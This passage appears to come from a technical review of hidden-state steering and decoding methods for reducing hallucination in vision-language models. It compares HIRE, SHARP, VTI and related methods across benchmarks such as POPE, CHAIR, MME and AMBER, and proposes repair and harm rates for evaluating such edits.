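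*Hallucination-aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses an averaged direction but makes its effect depend on the token. Its method, HIRE, trains one small network to represent a token's content and another to represent whether the token's hidden state comes from a reliable run. Both networks are trained on the same text paired with a clean photograph and with a noisy one. The content network learns to give the word "bowl" nearly the same code s in both runs and to keep that code apart from those of other words. The reliability network learns to give all tokens from clean runs similar codes t, whatever the word, and to separate them from tokens in noisy runs.

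HIRE then averages the difference between clean and noisy runs only in the reliability codes. If δ is this average and D is the network that turns the two codes back into a hidden state, the edit for a token is

Δ = D(s, t + δ) − D(s, t − δ)

The cancellation example shows why this can help. Let s be 1 for the first category and −1 for the second, let D(s, t) be (t, 2st), and let δ be 0.5. Then Δ is (1, 2) for the first category and (1, −2) for the second. The same δ produces both displacements because D multiplies it by the content s, whereas adding a fixed vector to the hidden state would displace both categories identically.

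In practice, HIRE does not fully separate content from reliability, and it preserves a word's identity better than visual details. The content network learns to treat the clean and noisy states of a word as equivalent, but noise also hides colours, counts and small objects. Information about whether the bowl is wooden may therefore end up in the reliability code, where averaging can remove it.

A further network, the router, selects which tokens to edit based on their hidden states after the first layer. Suo and colleagues train it on pairs of captions with high and low CHAIR scores. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 51.3% without an edit, 48.6% with the reliability network alone, 37.0% with the content network alone, and 30.4% with both. Adding the router hardly changed hallucination (30.2%) but reduced total computation by 27%. The result was stable, averaging 30.5% over five training runs.

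Suo and colleagues don't report coverage for these COCO captions, and several of their sample captions become shorter. One edited caption says a cloudy sky gives "the impression of a sunny day", a contradiction that CHAIR can't detect. On AMBER, coverage rose from 44.5% to 49.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell from 51.2% to 49.0% for the 13B version. The share of responses with a hallucination fell by about a third for the 7B version and by slightly less for the 13B version.

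### Results by type of content

Only two of these papers give separate scores for counts, positions and colours. Both use MME. Yin and colleagues also include results for ICT, which adds fixed mean differences:

| Method and model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster vectors, LLaVA-1.5 | 190.0 → 195.0 | 153.3 → 158.3 | 113.3 → 133.3 | 148.3 → 173.3 |
| Generated picture, LLaVA-1.5 | 190.0 → 193.0 | 155.0 → 156.7 | 128.3 → 150.0 | 170.0 → 167.7 |
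| Cluster vectors, Qwen-VL | 155.0 → 170.0 | 127.7 → 145.0 | 131.7 → 133.3 | 173.0 → 185.0 |
| ICT, Qwen-VL | 155.0 → 180.0 | 127.7 → 145.0 | 131.7 → 108.3 | 173.0 → 173.3 |

The last row is one of the few direct signs that a fixed edit can improve one kind of content and damage another. ICT gave Qwen-VL its largest gain on existence but lowered its position score by 23 points. One changed answer is worth at most 5 points, so at least five answers must have changed. A test on POPE alone would not have shown this drop. However, the same method raised LLaVA-1.5's position score.

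Yin and colleagues also merged their cluster vectors into one fixed vector. This vector helped less than choosing among the clusters, and it again lowered Qwen-VL's position score below the unedited model's.

The gains in the table are less certain than they look. Yin and colleagues report a total gain of 94.7 points for LLaVA-1.5. They ran the edited model with greedy decoding, but the baseline for that figure is much lower than the one they measured with greedy decoding. The table uses the greedy baseline, which gives a gain of 55 points. The baseline for Qwen-VL may be too low for the same reason. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 scores 148.3 on colour in one paper and 170.0 in the other, a gap almost as large as the 25-point gain from the cluster vectors.

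Shi and colleagues attribute their lower colour score to the text-to-image model's poor control of colour. This is plausible, but a single answer can change the score by more than the 2.3 points it dropped. Their gain in position is much larger. For counting, both methods improved LLaVA-1.5's score by no more than a single answer could, but Prefill-Time Intervention raised the count score in all three models its developers tested.

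What the contrast pairs are about seems to matter a great deal. Yin and colleagues rebuilt their database from POPE's existence questions and from PHD, which has more varied ones:

| Source of the vectors | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | AMBER relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER and SEED | 195.0 | 158.3 | 133.3 | 173.3 | 69.0 |
| PHD | 195.0 | 158.3 | 133.3 | 173.3 | 68.3 |
| POPE | 195.0 | 158.3 | 123.3 | 153.3 | 65.1 |

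With vectors from existence questions, the model kept its gains on existence and count, half of its gain on position and only a fifth of its gain on colour. The relation score was also lower. Vectors apparently have to be built from examples of colours and relations to help much with them. Some of the original vectors came from AMBER, which was also used as a test, but this overlap explains little of the improvement. The overall F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions was 87.2 with the original vectors and 86.9 with those from PHD.

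The papers on the other methods report little about attributes, counts and relations. The hallucination tests in *Learning to Steer* and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* cover only whether objects exist. Lyu and colleagues report only a total score for MME, and their evidence on colour is a single example, the black apple.

Suo and colleagues also report only totals for HIRE, which raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on AMBER's 14,216 yes/no questions from 67.0% to 79.2%. About 35% of these questions are about existence, so accuracy on them would have to rise by about 35 points to account for the whole gain. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from attributes, which make up 54% of the questions. Relations make up only 12%, so a 10-point drop on them would lower the total by just 1.2 points, and the total could easily rise even if accuracy on relations fell.

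## Can one true-or-false correction remove hallucination?

A binary correction treats hallucination as a single true-or-false property and moves every hidden state towards "true" in the same way. The evidence so far suggests that it can reduce hallucination but not remove it. The case for such a correction has four premises:

1. Faithful and hallucinated states are separable.
2. The direction that separates them is the same for different inputs.
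3. Moving a state along this direction changes the model's answer.
4. The new answer is the right one.

There is good evidence that the hidden states differ and that editing them changes answers, but the new answers are often still wrong. The evidence for a shared direction is mixed.

### Differences between faithful and hallucinated states

In *SHARP*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL, using questions from HaloQuest, a collection designed to trigger hallucinations. Some questions are about details the image doesn't show, which can lead the model to guess from language patterns. Others contain a false premise, such as a question about the colour of a chair that isn't there. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as right or wrong.

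For both types of question, the probes could predict from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt whether the answer would be right. The separation between right and wrong answers grew until about layers 10 to 15 and then levelled off. This agrees with the TruthPrInt detector and with the separable activations that Activation Steering Decoding relies on.

However, the model has not yet written anything at that position, so the state can't contain the error itself. The probe may instead detect that the question is hard.

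The same problem affects a test by Xu and colleagues, who asked LLaVA-1.5 ten questions about each photograph and counted the photograph as hallucinated if any answer was wrong. They compared the model's embedding of each photograph with its embedding of a true caption. The average cosine similarity was 0.158 for 500 photographs without errors and −0.122 for 500 with errors. The gap is large, but crowded or unclear photographs probably produce both more errors and lower similarity.

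Even if these signals mostly reflect how hard a question is, a gate could use them to control when edits are applied. But a direction from hard questions to easy ones contains no information about the right answer.

### Evidence for a shared direction

The best evidence for a shared direction comes from text models. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to questions that a model can answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. They then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful, a persona, or a story with typos about two students taking a test. Between 3.7 and 13.9% of the answers became wrong.

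Different types of prompt caused mostly different errors, with any two types sharing only 29 to 47% of all the errors that either one caused. Yet Simhi and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the errors from one type also worked on another. It did almost as well as a probe trained on the second type, with a gap of less than 5%. The errors therefore seem to share some internal feature.

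The main evidence that a single correction could work in multimodal models is that vectors and detectors often transfer between datasets or models. A vector from COCO photographs can improve answers about GQA photographs, and TruthPrInt's detector worked on other models after alignment.

However, even if one detector works for different kinds of errors, one correction may not fix them all. A probe can detect the errors from something they have in common, such as low confidence, but a correction also has to deal with how they differ.

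### Separate vectors for separate causes

Wu and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish hallucinations caused by language habits from those caused by false premises, and it worked well. But the two groups contain different types of question, so the probe may have detected the type of question rather than the cause of the error.

For each cause, they subtracted the mean hidden state before wrong answers from the mean before right ones. SHARP adds a mixture of the two vectors at layer 10:

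h' = h + α[βv_T + (1 − β)v_C]

v_T is the vector for language habits, and v_C is the vector for conflicts between the prompt and the image. On POPE's adversarial split, either vector alone raised Qwen-VL's accuracy, and a β of about 0.4 worked best.

Because β is the same for every input, the expression in brackets is a fixed vector. If v_T were (1, 0) and v_C were (0, 1), SHARP would add a multiple of (0.4, 0.6) to every state. The result suggests that a vector built from two causes is better than a vector built from one, but the edit is still an ordinary mean shift.

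The correction also has the side effects expected from a mean shift. On MME, LLaVA-1.5's count score rose from 103.3 to 155.0 and its colour score from 128.3 to 180.0, but its position score fell from 108.3 to 103.3. Qwen-VL lost 10 points on position, which must involve at least two changed answers, and LLaVA-NeXT lost 15 on count, which must involve at least three.

The caption results are harder to interpret. SHARP lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 52.8 to 34.8%, but coverage fell from 77.3 to 59.7%, which contradicts the paper's claim that SHARP doesn't make captions less informative. By Lee's figures, ending the captions early would have reduced hallucination more while losing less coverage. On AMBER, however, coverage rose from 50.3 to 52.1% while the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 51.0 to 39.2%. Either the edit affects the two sets of photographs very differently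 or one of the coverage figures is wrong.

### Obvious and elusive errors

In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divided hallucinations by how easily people notice them. Forty volunteers had 15 seconds to find the wrong word, if there was one, in a short description of an image. Five people judged each description. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them found it, and as elusive if no more than two found it or if three found it slowly. The final dataset has 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 accurate descriptions. The elusive errors tend to concern materials, small details and local relations.

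For each type, Pang and colleagues computed the mean difference r between hallucinated and accurate examples, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from the hidden states:

x' = x − α(r · x)r

The models then judged whether a description matched its image by answering "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The table shows changes in the average probability of wrong and right answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong, obvious errors | Wrong, elusive errors | Right, obvious errors | Right, accurate descriptions |
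|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 | +5.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 | +2.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 | +9.1 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 | +17.0 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 | +32.8 | +1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 | +18.5 | −3.3 |

In every model in the table, one direction works better than the other on both obvious and elusive errors. The better one is the obvious direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-OneVision, and the elusive direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table therefore doesn't support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that each direction works best on its own type of error. The directions do specialise in a weaker sense, because the elusive direction always has a larger effect on elusive errors relative to its effect on obvious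 ones. In two of the models, a mixture of the directions worked better than either alone.

The two directions become more similar in deeper layers, which could mean that the model comes to represent both types of error in a common way. But some similarity is built into the method, because both calculations subtract the same average for accurate descriptions. Even if both directions were pure sampling noise, their cosine similarity would be about 0.3 with samples of this size, assuming that states vary equally in all three groups.

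Reducing wrong answers does not always produce more right ones. When Pang and colleagues removed the obvious direction from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probability of a wrong answer to obvious errors fell by 32 points, but 26 of those points went to "Uncertain" rather than to the right answer. In the two larger models, nearly all of the reduction went to the right answer.

The right answer for every hallucinated description is "No", so an edit that simply pushed the models towards "No" would look like a correction. The last column is a partial check, because such a push should also lower accuracy on accurate descriptions. Accuracy there fell by at most 3.7 points and sometimes rose. This is encouraging, although a push would barely lower accuracy if the models were already very confident about those descriptions.

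### When trusting the image more makes things worse

Many edits are based on the assumption that a model hallucinates because it relies too little on the image. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* tests this assumption with two vectors. The first represents a preference for the image over the model's general knowledge and comes from pictures that violate common sense. The second represents a preference for the image over the text of the prompt and comes from conflicts between the two, such as an image of an apple paired with text about an orange, and the reverse.

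Both vectors are the weights of a linear regression that predicts the model's preference from the output of its feed-forward blocks. The edit adds or subtracts them in layers 11 to 14. These are the shares of captions with an invented object, in percent, at a strength of 1 in each direction:

| Model | Unedited | Towards text over image | Towards image over text | Towards knowledge over image | Towards image over knowledge |
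|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Shikra | 61.0 | 65.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8 | 41.0 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 48.2 |

This is strong evidence that moving along a direction changes what a model writes. For LLaVA-1.5, doubling the strength of the shift towards the image over the text lowered the share further, to 18.8%. But the sweep doesn't include coverage, so some of these captions may also describe less of the image.

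Whether adding or subtracting a vector helps depends on the model and the vector. Favouring the image over the text helped LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, but Qwen-VL did better when the edit favoured the text. Favouring general knowledge over the image also helped LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, possibly because COCO photographs mostly show ordinary scenes, where general knowledge is usually right. The same edit might do badly on images that contradict general knowledge, such as a photograph of a black banana.

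In a few cases, adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered hallucination. This happened with the image–knowledge vector in LLaVA-1.5 and with the image–text vector in InstructBLIP, where the share fell from 52.6% to 38.4% in one direction and to 49.4% in the other. In these cases, at least part of the reduction probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from what the vector represents.

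The two vectors are almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity in the four layers of four models averaged 0.033 in absolute value, compared with about 0.012 for random vectors of 4,096 numbers. A model's preference for the image therefore has at least two fairly independent parts. The cluster-specific vectors in Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering also suggest that one direction is not enough. But the method in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* adds one fixed combination of the two vectors per layer, chosen separately for each model and scaled by position in captions. The method was tested only on object hallucination, in models of about 7 billion parameters.

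### The limit of a fixed vector

A fixed vector has a strict limit at the last layer. Let u_cat and u_dog be the rows of the scoring matrix for the two words. Leaving normalisation aside, the gap between their scores after the edit is

(u_cat − u_dog) · (h + αv) = (u_cat − u_dog) · h + α(u_cat − u_dog) · v

The last term doesn't contain h, so it has the same value, k, for every image. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa but "cat" is ahead by 0.5, correcting the error requires a k below −0.5. If another photograph shows a cat on a leash but "dog" is ahead by 0.5, correcting that error requires a k above 0.5, so no single value can correct both.

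Normalisation doesn't remove this limit in LLaVA-1.5. Its language model divides the final state by a measure of the state's length, which differs between images but is always positive. Dividing both words' scores by the same positive number can't change which word scores higher.

A fixed offset can still correct a habit that runs through many images. Suppose the edit adds αb_w to the score of each word w. As α rises from zero, the model's average cross-entropy on a fixed set of texts initially changes at the rate

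Σ b_w × (average probability the model gives w − actual frequency of w)

If the model gives "chair" too much probability overall, lowering the word's score helps. If the model's average probability for every word matches the word's actual frequency, the rate of change of cross-entropy with respect to the correction strength α is zero at α = 0. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of α here, no correction strength can then lower it, even if the model confuses cats and dogs in individual photographs.

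Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, a small edit of strength α always increases cross-entropy, by about half of α² times the average variance of the changes in word scores. They also found that cross-entropy follows a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in real models on ordinary web text. A model that hallucinates has not learned perfectly, so a fixed edit can still help it, but only where its errors have a common direction.

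The limit is weaker at earlier layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final state, before rescaling, as

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α), the contribution of the later layers, can differ from image to image even though αv does not.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let the gap between "cat" and "dog" be

habit + (share of attention on the image) × (evidence in the image)

For the dog on the sofa, habit is 0.9 because cats often appear with sofas, and the evidence is −2. For the cat on the leash, habit is −0.9 and the evidence is 2. With 20% of attention on the image, the model gets both wrong. Now suppose an earlier edit raises that share to 60% for every image:

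| Photograph | Unedited gap | Fixed offset of −0.7 at the last layer | More attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 0.5 (cat) | −0.2 (dog) | −0.3 (dog) |
| Cat on a leash | −0.5 (dog) | −1.2 (dog) | 0.3 (cat) |

The same vector can correct opposite errors if it makes the model use evidence already in the image. This is the best theoretical argument for a uniform edit, but it assumes that the evidence is right and that the edit has no other effects.

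The second assumption fails if the edit is too strong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the scores no longer depend on the input. Normalisation keeps R(α) bounded, so αv eventually outweighs everything else. In REVIS, Wu and colleagues got repetitive and empty captions from the unprojected vector, which may be an early stage of this effect.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, for text models, that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a real prompt would produce. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a mean difference, even at moderate strength, recreates the state from a faithful run. The steered state may still be very close to a real one, so the theorem doesn't show that the later layers will respond badly.

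### Why yes/no tests favour a constant push

On a yes/no test, reducing a model's overall tendency to answer "yes" can be enough to raise accuracy. In tests by Xu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 91% of POPE's questions about present objects and 35% of the adversarial questions about absent ones. With VTI, these rates fell to 87% and 26%, and accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.5%.

A constant push towards "no" could have done the same. A standard model of such decisions assumes that the evidence scores for present and absent objects form two bell curves of equal width, and that the answer is "yes" above some threshold. A constant push moves only the threshold. LLaVA-1.5's two rates imply that the centres of the curves are 1.73 standard deviations apart. With the best possible threshold, unedited LLaVA-1.5 would get 80.6% right, almost exactly VTI's score. With VTI, the distance between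 the centres was 1.77, so the edit hardly improved LLaVA-1.5's ability to distinguish present objects from absent ones.

REVIS seems to have had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-VL. It made the model answer "yes" more often, and by the same calculation the distance between the curves fell from 2.4 to 2.3. The model's small gain in accuracy on the adversarial split therefore probably came from a better threshold.

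The same push can help one model and harm another. In Xu and colleagues' results, unedited Qwen2.5-VL recognised only 78% of the objects that were present and wrongly answered "yes" for 5% of those that were absent. A push of the size that works best for LLaVA-1.5, measured in standard deviations, would lower Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 86% to about 80%.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested a crude push towards "yes" in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. Their work concerns contrastive decoding, not hidden states, but the problem with the benchmark is the same. In their set-up, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions in the random split. They added a rule that forces a "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, more than Leng and colleagues' contrastive decoding did (88.6%).

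The rule uses no new information about the image. The reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that the model went from recognising 76% of present objects to 84%, while its rate of wrong "yes" answers rose from 2.1% to 4.6%. As with VTI on Qwen-VL, accuracy rose even though the model invented objects more often.

The model already answered "yes" too often on the adversarial questions about GQA photographs. Contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell, as expected, from 80.9% to 78.0%.

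*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures this bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". On the adversarial COCO split, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a bias of about +13 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' tests and −7 in Yin and colleagues' tests. Different prompts or decoding settings probably explain the gap. A constant correction that appears to work in one laboratory could therefore fail in another, even with the same model and questions.

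Some of the bias toward "yes" seems to come from the language model. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a high share of "yes" answers even without an image. With an image, the share generally rises from the random to the popular to the adversarial split. A fixed edit is well suited to correcting the part of this bias that is the same for every question, but it does not correct individual misperceptions.

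### When the right answer is missing

An edit can only bring out an answer that the model has some basis for. Simhi and colleagues tested this by steering a model on two groups of trivia questions it had answered wrongly. With a plain prompt, the model had answered each question in the first group correctly six times out of six, and it failed only after the prompt changed. It had failed each question in the second group all six times. The researchers built a separate mean-difference vector for each group and applied it to 48 attention heads.

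Steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors when the model had the knowledge, but only 5 to 7% when it apparently didn't. This difference appeared in all three models and with all four types of prompt. It supports the idea that steering makes existing knowledge easier to use, but at least 79% of errors remained even when the model could answer the question.

The comparison may overstate the role of knowledge. A small change in the prompt had turned these right answers into wrong ones, so the right answer probably still scored almost as high as the wrong one. Many different edits might have restored it, and testing random edits of the same length would show how many do.

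A multimodal model gets much of the relevant information from the photograph, through the vision encoder. Suppose the encoder produces the same vectors for a wooden bowl and a brown plastic one. If the question is also the same, every later hidden state will be identical, and the model will describe both bowls the same way after any edit computed from those states. This applies to both elaborate image-specific edits and a mean shift.

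A complete loss of this kind is probably rare, but small differences in the encoder's output can change the model's answer. Xu and colleagues flipped LLaVA-1.5's answers by changing each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. In 500 successful cases, the projected image tokens changed by an average of 5.7% of their length, and the later hidden states of the text tokens by 2.6%. Many right answers can therefore become wrong after a small change. A small edit might also turn a wrong answer into a right one, but finding that edit may require information about the particular image.

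Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 in two ways. Training on these altered images raised average POPE accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1%, while using hallucinated captions as the negative examples raised it only to 84.9%. They conclude that the improvement comes from fixing perception. This is plausible, but the training objective was designed for pairs of images, which may have made training with captions less effective.

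The fine-tuned model's counting accuracy also rose from 67.3% to 70.5% on 1,000 questions, although its training included no counting task. Better visual features can apparently reduce more than one type of error. But captions improved only slightly, with CHAIR_S falling from 50.8% to 49.4%. Language habits probably matter more in captioning, so even a good fix for misperception leaves many hallucinations.

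### Labels, directions and edits

Arguments about binary corrections often combine three separate choices. A binary label sorts the training examples into two groups, such as faithful and hallucinated. A single direction restricts all corrections to one line, although their size and sign can vary. A uniform edit adds the same displacement to every state. Existing methods combine these choices in different ways:

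| Method | Labels | Directions | Change to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI's textual vectors | Faithful or hallucinated | One per layer | The same for every state |
| SHARP | Right or wrong, for each of two causes | Two, in a fixed mixture | The same for every state |
| Removal, Pang and colleagues | Accurate or hallucinated, for each of two types | One at a time | Depends on the state |
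| HIRE | Clean or noisy image | One, in the reliability code | Depends on the token's content |
| TruthPrInt | Truthful or hallucinated | None for editing | None; the model rewrites the sentence |

The cat and dog example rules out a uniform edit at the last layer as a general remedy. A single direction could still work if the edit moved one photograph's state towards "cat" and the other's towards "dog" along the same line, but choosing the sign would require knowing which animal each photograph shows.

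The evidence that hallucinations have separate causes and types counts against correcting them all with a single direction. That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because one of Pang and colleagues' directions was always better on both types of error, and SHARP's two vectors both helped on the same benchmark. The results in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* are stronger evidence against the idea that relying more on the image is the right correction for every model.

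None of this rules out using binary labels. The clearest evidence is in *Learning to Steer*, where the mean vector and the predicted vectors come from the same pairs of right and wrong answers, but only the predicted vectors improved accuracy on POPE.

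## Testing an intervention before relying on it

The same average score can come from very different changes to individual answers, so published averages are a poor guide to whether an edit is safe to use. A better test has six steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the photographs, the token limit and the decoding method. Greedy decoding is simplest because the unedited model then gives the same answer every time. With random sampling, some answers change between runs even without an edit, so a second unedited run should measure how many.
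2. Choose the layers, tokens and strength on separate photographs, then leave them alone.
3. Run every item with and without the edit.
4. Count the answers that go from wrong to right and those that go from right to wrong.
5. Repeat the test with several random vectors of the same length. In *Learning to Steer*, random vectors did slightly better than the mean vector on two of POPE's three splits.
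6. Test abilities that the edit should leave alone, such as general knowledge or reading text in images.

Tests of unrelated abilities can reveal damage that hallucination benchmarks miss. Yin and colleagues report that ICT raised LLaVA-1.5's score on HallusionBench, a set of misleading images and questions, from 50.2 to 52.7, but lowered its MM-Vet score from 38.9 to 33.4. VTI lowered the model's scores by about a point each on ScienceQA, which asks school science questions, and ViQuAE, which tests knowledge about people and things in pictures.

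Unexpectedly large gains need an explanation too. Yin and colleagues' cluster vectors raised accuracy from 52.8% to 62.3% on ScienceQA and from 43.4% to 56.0% on ViQuAE, although correcting hallucinations shouldn't add to a model's scientific knowledge. Some of the vectors come from multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain may come from the model handling that format better.

### Repairs and harms

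Huang proposes two rates for comparing answers with and without an edit. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that the edit makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong:

repair rate = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁)

harm rate = n₁₀ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁)

The counts n₀₀, n₀₁, n₁₀ and n₁₁ group the questions by whether the model answered correctly without the edit (first subscript) and with it (second subscript), where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The edit changes accuracy by (n₀₁ − n₁₀)/N, where N is the total number of questions.

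Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, and a developer tries two edits:

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers made right | 60 | 110 |
| Right answers made wrong | 30 | 80 |
| Accuracy with the edit | 88% | 88% |
| Repair rate | 60/150 = 40% | 110/150 = 73% |
| Harm rate | 30/850 = 3.5% | 80/850 = 9.4% |

Both edits gain 3 points, but edit B turns almost three times as many right answers wrong. Its gain is also less certain, with a standard error of about 1.4 points compared with 0.9 for edit A, because it changes more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

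Edit A is safer if the developer has to apply the same edit to every question. Edit B has more potential with a gate. A perfect gate, which applied the edit only where it helped, would bring accuracy to 91% with edit A and 96% with edit B.

The same approach works for captions. Removing an invented object counts as a repair, and dropping a real object or adding a new invented one counts as a harm.

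Huang suggests using these rates in a narrower experiment that nobody seems to have run. In some runs, the hidden state drifts away from a reference partway through the network, but the final answer is still right. An edit that pulls every drifting state back could make those answers wrong. Huang would therefore apply the same edit to runs that recover on their own and to runs that don't.

### What POPE and CHAIR miss

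POPE doesn't show which objects a model would invent in its own description. CHAIR does, but both benchmarks test only whether an object is present, so a caption that calls a white refrigerator black gets the same CHAIR score as a correct one.

Better scores on object existence can hide worse performance on relations. Zhang and colleagues, who developed TLVS, also tested the steering method VISTA on LLaVA-1.5. The model's average POPE score rose from 85.1 to 86.4, and its AMBER F1 score for existence rose from 83.2 to 87.6, but its F1 score for relations fell from 62.4 to 55.9.

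MMHAL-Bench covers more types of error, including counting and spatial relations. Liu and colleagues found that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average score in all eight of the benchmark's categories, but each category has only about 12 questions.

Papers should also report the share of "yes" answers, since a change in that share can raise accuracy by itself. Zhang and colleagues, who developed MESA, found that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 71.4 to 79.1%. Their precision and recall scores imply the following:

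| AMBER yes/no questions | Unedited | VTI | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers (34% would be correct) | 41% | 29% | 37% |
| Errors when the right answer is "no" | 27% | 12% | 15% |
| Errors when the right answer is "yes" | 32% | 38% | 18% |

With VTI, the model wrongly answered "no" more often. More than 250 right answers must have become wrong, even though overall accuracy rose by almost 8 points. The correct answer to about two thirds of the questions is "no", so answering "no" more often tends to raise accuracy. MESA reduced both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers.

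On POPE's adversarial COCO questions, the cluster vectors raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0 to 83.1%, but the rate of wrong "yes" answers also rose, from 14.8 to 18.5%, as the share of "yes" answers grew from 44 to 52%. On the adversarial GQA questions, the same method lowered the rate of wrong "yes" answers from 29 to 23%.

### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer, and the model should decline. POPE and CHAIR have no such questions, so declining needs its own test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, used 512 questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Of these questions, 166 are unanswerable. They tested contrastive decoding rather than edits to hidden states, and counted how many of the unanswerable questions each model declined:

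| Model | Normal decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.5% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25.3% | 6.0% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 16.3% | 15.1% |

The drop has two causes. Contrastive decoding first excludes words with a low original probability, and these often include the word that begins a refusal. Telling the model it may decline can bring that word back, but the subtraction then lowers its score, because models are usually more likely to decline when the photograph is noisy.

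Suppose the instruction raises the score of "unknown" relative to a specific answer by 1.0 with the clean photograph and by 1.8 with the noisy one. With w set to 1, the contrast reduces the instruction's effect to 2 × 1.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. The remedy in *Lost in Contrast* is to calculate the contrast without the instruction and add the instruction's effect separately, so the full 1.0 remains.

With this remedy, Qwen2.5-VL declined 79% of the unanswerable questions. But the reported precision implies that it also declined about 35% of the answerable ones, up from 1% with normal decoding. A test therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

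A steering vector could have the same side effect if it moves hidden states away from those produced by a noisy or missing image, since a model should decline to answer in those cases. REVIS even uses refusals to build one of its vectors.

When a model declines some questions, its error rate also depends on whether those questions are counted. Huang separates errors per question asked from errors per question answered. If a model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong, both rates are 15%. If an edit makes it decline 200 questions and it gets 120 of the other 800 wrong, errors per question asked fall to 12%, but errors per question answered stay at 15%.

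### Why papers disagree about the same method

VTI's effect on LLaVA-1.5 varies a great deal between papers. The reduction in CHAIR_S ranges from 2.6 to 17 points in the four sets of results compared earlier. The average scores on POPE's COCO questions disagree too:

| Source | Unedited | VTI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 79.8 | 86.5 | +6.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | 81.4 | 86.5 | +5.1 |
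| Zhang and colleagues (MESA) | 81.4 | 85.8 | +4.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TLVS) | 85.1 | 84.8 | −0.3 |

Several differences in set-up probably contribute:

- Photographs: CHAIR results usually come from 500 or 1,000 random COCO photographs. With two separate samples of 500, the difference in CHAIR_S has a standard error of about 3 points, even for the same model.
- Token limit: in REVIS's tests, unedited Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR_S was more than twice as high with a limit of 512 tokens as with 64.
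- Decoding: in the MESA paper, the unedited model's CHAIR_S ranged from 48.8 to 52.8% across six decoding methods, which didn't include Liu and colleagues' beam search.
- Prompt: small changes in wording can matter. In *Lost in Contrast*, rewording the instruction about declining changed a combined score for right answers and justified refusals by up to 9.3 points.
- Strength: Liu and colleagues used visual and textual strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 for captions in the preprint, but 0.9 for both on POPE. Their best results on the two benchmarks therefore come from different versions of the edit.

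Some of the disagreement comes from how papers compile their tables. The TLVS paper reports the same results for VTI as Liu and colleagues' paper (CHAIR_S 35.8%, CHAIR_I 11.1%, coverage 76.8%) but compares them with a different unedited model. As a result, VTI appears to lower coverage from 78.9%, whereas in the original comparison it raised coverage from 75.2%.

Yin and colleagues report the same CHAIR scores as Liu and colleagues for the unedited model, VTI and two other methods. If they copied these scores, their reported reduction from 51.0% to 30.8% compares a beam-search baseline with their own results from greedy decoding.

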